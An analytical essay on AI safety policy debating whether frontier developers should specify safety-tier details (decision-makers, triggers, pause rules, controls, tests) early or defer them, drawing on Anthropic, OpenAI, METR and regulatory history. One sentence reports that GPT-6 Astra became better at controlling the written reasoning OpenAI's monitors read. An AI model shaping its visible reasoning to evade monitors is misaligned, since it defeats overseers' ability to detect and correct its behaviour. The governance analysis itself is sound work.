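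Anthropic's 2023 pause rule was not time-consistent, because the company decided as the higher thresholds came closer that stopping alone would be a mistake. *Technology Speed Limits* does not argue for stopping as early as possible. It describes the 2023 open letter's call for a pause on giant AI experiments as seeming premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal.

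A public target can also make people build faster, as EK2 did for geneticists and the ASL-3 standard did for Anthropic's researchers. Work towards a slightly wrong target may still be useful. If a wrong rule gave half the protection of a right one, writing the tests now would cost 12 instead of 16, which is close to the 10 for deferral. Specifying the facility would then cost 12 instead of 21.

A target that nobody knows how to reach may have little effect, as with EK3, or a bad effect, as Holden Karnofsky thought ASL-4 had.

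### The case for early detail

Supporters of early detail want to bind a company before commercial pressure peaks. A developer whose models are far from a tier gives up little by accepting strict terms, while one with a finished product has customers waiting. But early terms bind a company only if it cannot rewrite them. Anthropic withdrew its promise about ASL-4 less than eight weeks before it first used ASL-3. An airline that disliked the FAA's permitted shutdown rate could not change it. The case for binding a company early is therefore largely a case for giving somebody else a say over amendments.

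Specifying a tier early also gives people time to build what it requires. This is the best supported of the three claims, because some security measures take years to put in place and Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready when Claude Opus 4 was. But extra time does not create demand, as manufacturers had the requirements for A1 from 1983 and few thought an A1 product would sell.

The third claim is that written detail lets outsiders check a developer. Readers could compare METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration with a published threshold, which they could not have done if the policy had said only "dramatic acceleration". But even a precise figure is of limited use if the evidence behind it is secret, as most of METR's best evidence was.

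Checking also depends on what the detail describes. Buhl, Sett and colleagues point out in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that a list of good practices a developer has followed does not by itself explain why the system is safe enough.

### The case for deferral

The main argument for waiting is that detailed rules become outdated. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, warns that premature regulation may lock in early designs and stifle experimentation, and that legal overreaction does more harm as societies govern more through statutes and regulations. The cases support the argument for waiting when the details are exact figures or particular techniques. Anthropic soon dropped its sixfold buffer, and GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read.

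They support it much less for triggers, since OpenAI applied its Critical trigger for cybersecurity unchanged after 16 months. Part of the damage from stale rules also comes from having no way to change them. NIH's recombinant DNA rules caused less trouble once there was a procedure for amending them.

Opponents of writing detailed rules early also fear that doing so misdirects effort. Karnofsky had this worry about Anthropic's ASL-3 security work, and Digital's cancelled VAX project is a clearer example. In both cases, people aimed at a specific result without checking often enough whether it was still the most useful one.

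The last objection is that detailed rules encourage people to follow the letter and forget the purpose. *From Principles to Rules* warns that specific rules can lead to a box-ticking attitude. Buhl and colleagues write that industries such as energy and transport relied on design rules until a series of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s. Critics said the rules did not encourage developers to examine the safety of the whole system, and safety arguments emerged as the alternative.

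Vague wording has a similar problem, since a developer that promises only that it "may consider pausing" can comply without pausing. Critics of safety arguments say they give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety arguments work, although most practitioners think they do. The researchers still favour them for more capable systems, since highly specific promises may not suit poorly understood models and rapidly changing safeguards.

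### Which parts to fix first

The three arguments for early detail are strongest for outcomes, pause rules and safeguards that take years to build, while the arguments for deferral are strongest for tests and exact figures. The table lists the parts of a tier by when to specify them, earliest first.

| Part of the tier | When to fix it | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Person who decides | Now | The people available today may be insiders, and an early appointment entrenches them |
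| Date for review | Now | Reviewers miss dates, and a calendar does not follow the pace of the technology |
| Outcome | Now, if drafters can describe the harm | A company can declare a vague outcome met, and may be unable to reach a strict one |
| Trigger | At least one tier ahead, with the measurement open to revision | A bad trigger stops harmless work or misses dangerous work |
| Pause rule | Together with the trigger | A costly pause tempts people to deny that they have reached the tier |
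| Controls | Years ahead if they have long lead times; otherwise as the tier approaches | The controls that take longest are the most expensive to get wrong |
| Tests | Last, but before work at the tier begins | By then the people writing the tests know which result they want |

A drafter can choose who will decide without knowing anything about the future hazard. The choice gets harder once a product is waiting for a decision, because everyone involved then knows how each candidate is likely to rule. The worry about insiders is serious, and the best answer is probably to have one body assess the evidence and another decide, as in the five programmes that McCray and colleagues found. METR has begun to assess the evidence for Anthropic, but the company still controls what METR may publish.

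Because technology advances unevenly, a drafter can require a review after a set time, such as six months, or after a certain increase in computing power, whichever comes first. Missed dates are harder to prevent. The Environmental Protection Agency resumed several late reviews because people could take it to court, but people usually can't sue to enforce a voluntary policy. The policy could instead apply stricter interim safeguards automatically if a review is late. A company could still delete that provision, but it would have to do so openly.

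A standard can set the required outcome early and leave the means open, as the two designs for BSL-4 show. For AI, Buhl and colleagues sketch an example of a numerical threshold, under which a risk is unacceptable if a system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. A company can't easily claim to be below that threshold without showing its reasoning, but nobody can yet measure such a small probability for an AI system. A drafter may do better to describe the attackers a safeguard must stop, as RAND did with its security levels, and ask an outside reviewer to judge the company's argument that the safeguard would work.

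For the next tier's trigger, drafters should describe the harm early and expect to improve the measurement later, as the Environmental Protection Agency did with particles. The measurement may still change a lot. Anthropic has already used three definitions of automated AI research in 2026. A change could be a correction or a way to avoid triggering the tier, and outsiders need to be able to tell which. A developer could report results under both the old and new definitions for about a year, so that anyone can see when a model meets the old definition but not the new one and ask why.

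**Pause rule.** Karnofsky felt the pressure that the table describes, and a narrower pause would relieve some of it. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest run on hold while smaller ones continued. A good pause rule would specify in advance which work stops, which may continue, and what conditions must be met before the rest resumes. Such a rule would make the admission easier if the missing safeguard took weeks to build. If the safeguard took three years, even a narrow pause would be very expensive, and people would doubt that the company would keep to it. A pause rule is therefore more believable when the company has already started on the safeguards that take longest to build.

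**Controls.** The invented example favours an early start on a secure facility by a wide margin, but a real facility could cost tens of billions of dollars, and nobody knows how likely a design is to be wrong. Drafters can reduce the regret from a wrong choice by working in small steps. They can set the requirements for the site and the chips first, then leave the monitoring software until they know which model it has to monitor. They should also state the purpose of each early control, so that engineers can replace it if they find something better.

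Tests are the least comfortable part to leave until later, because late tests are the easiest to adjust to get a desired result. Drafters can settle some things early, including the deadline, who writes the tests, and a rule that this person does not answer to the team releasing the model. Anthropic's 2023 promise about ASL-4 tests included such a deadline. The content of the tests usually has to wait. OpenAI could not have written its trap test for Astra a year earlier, because the accident on which it based the test had not yet happened.
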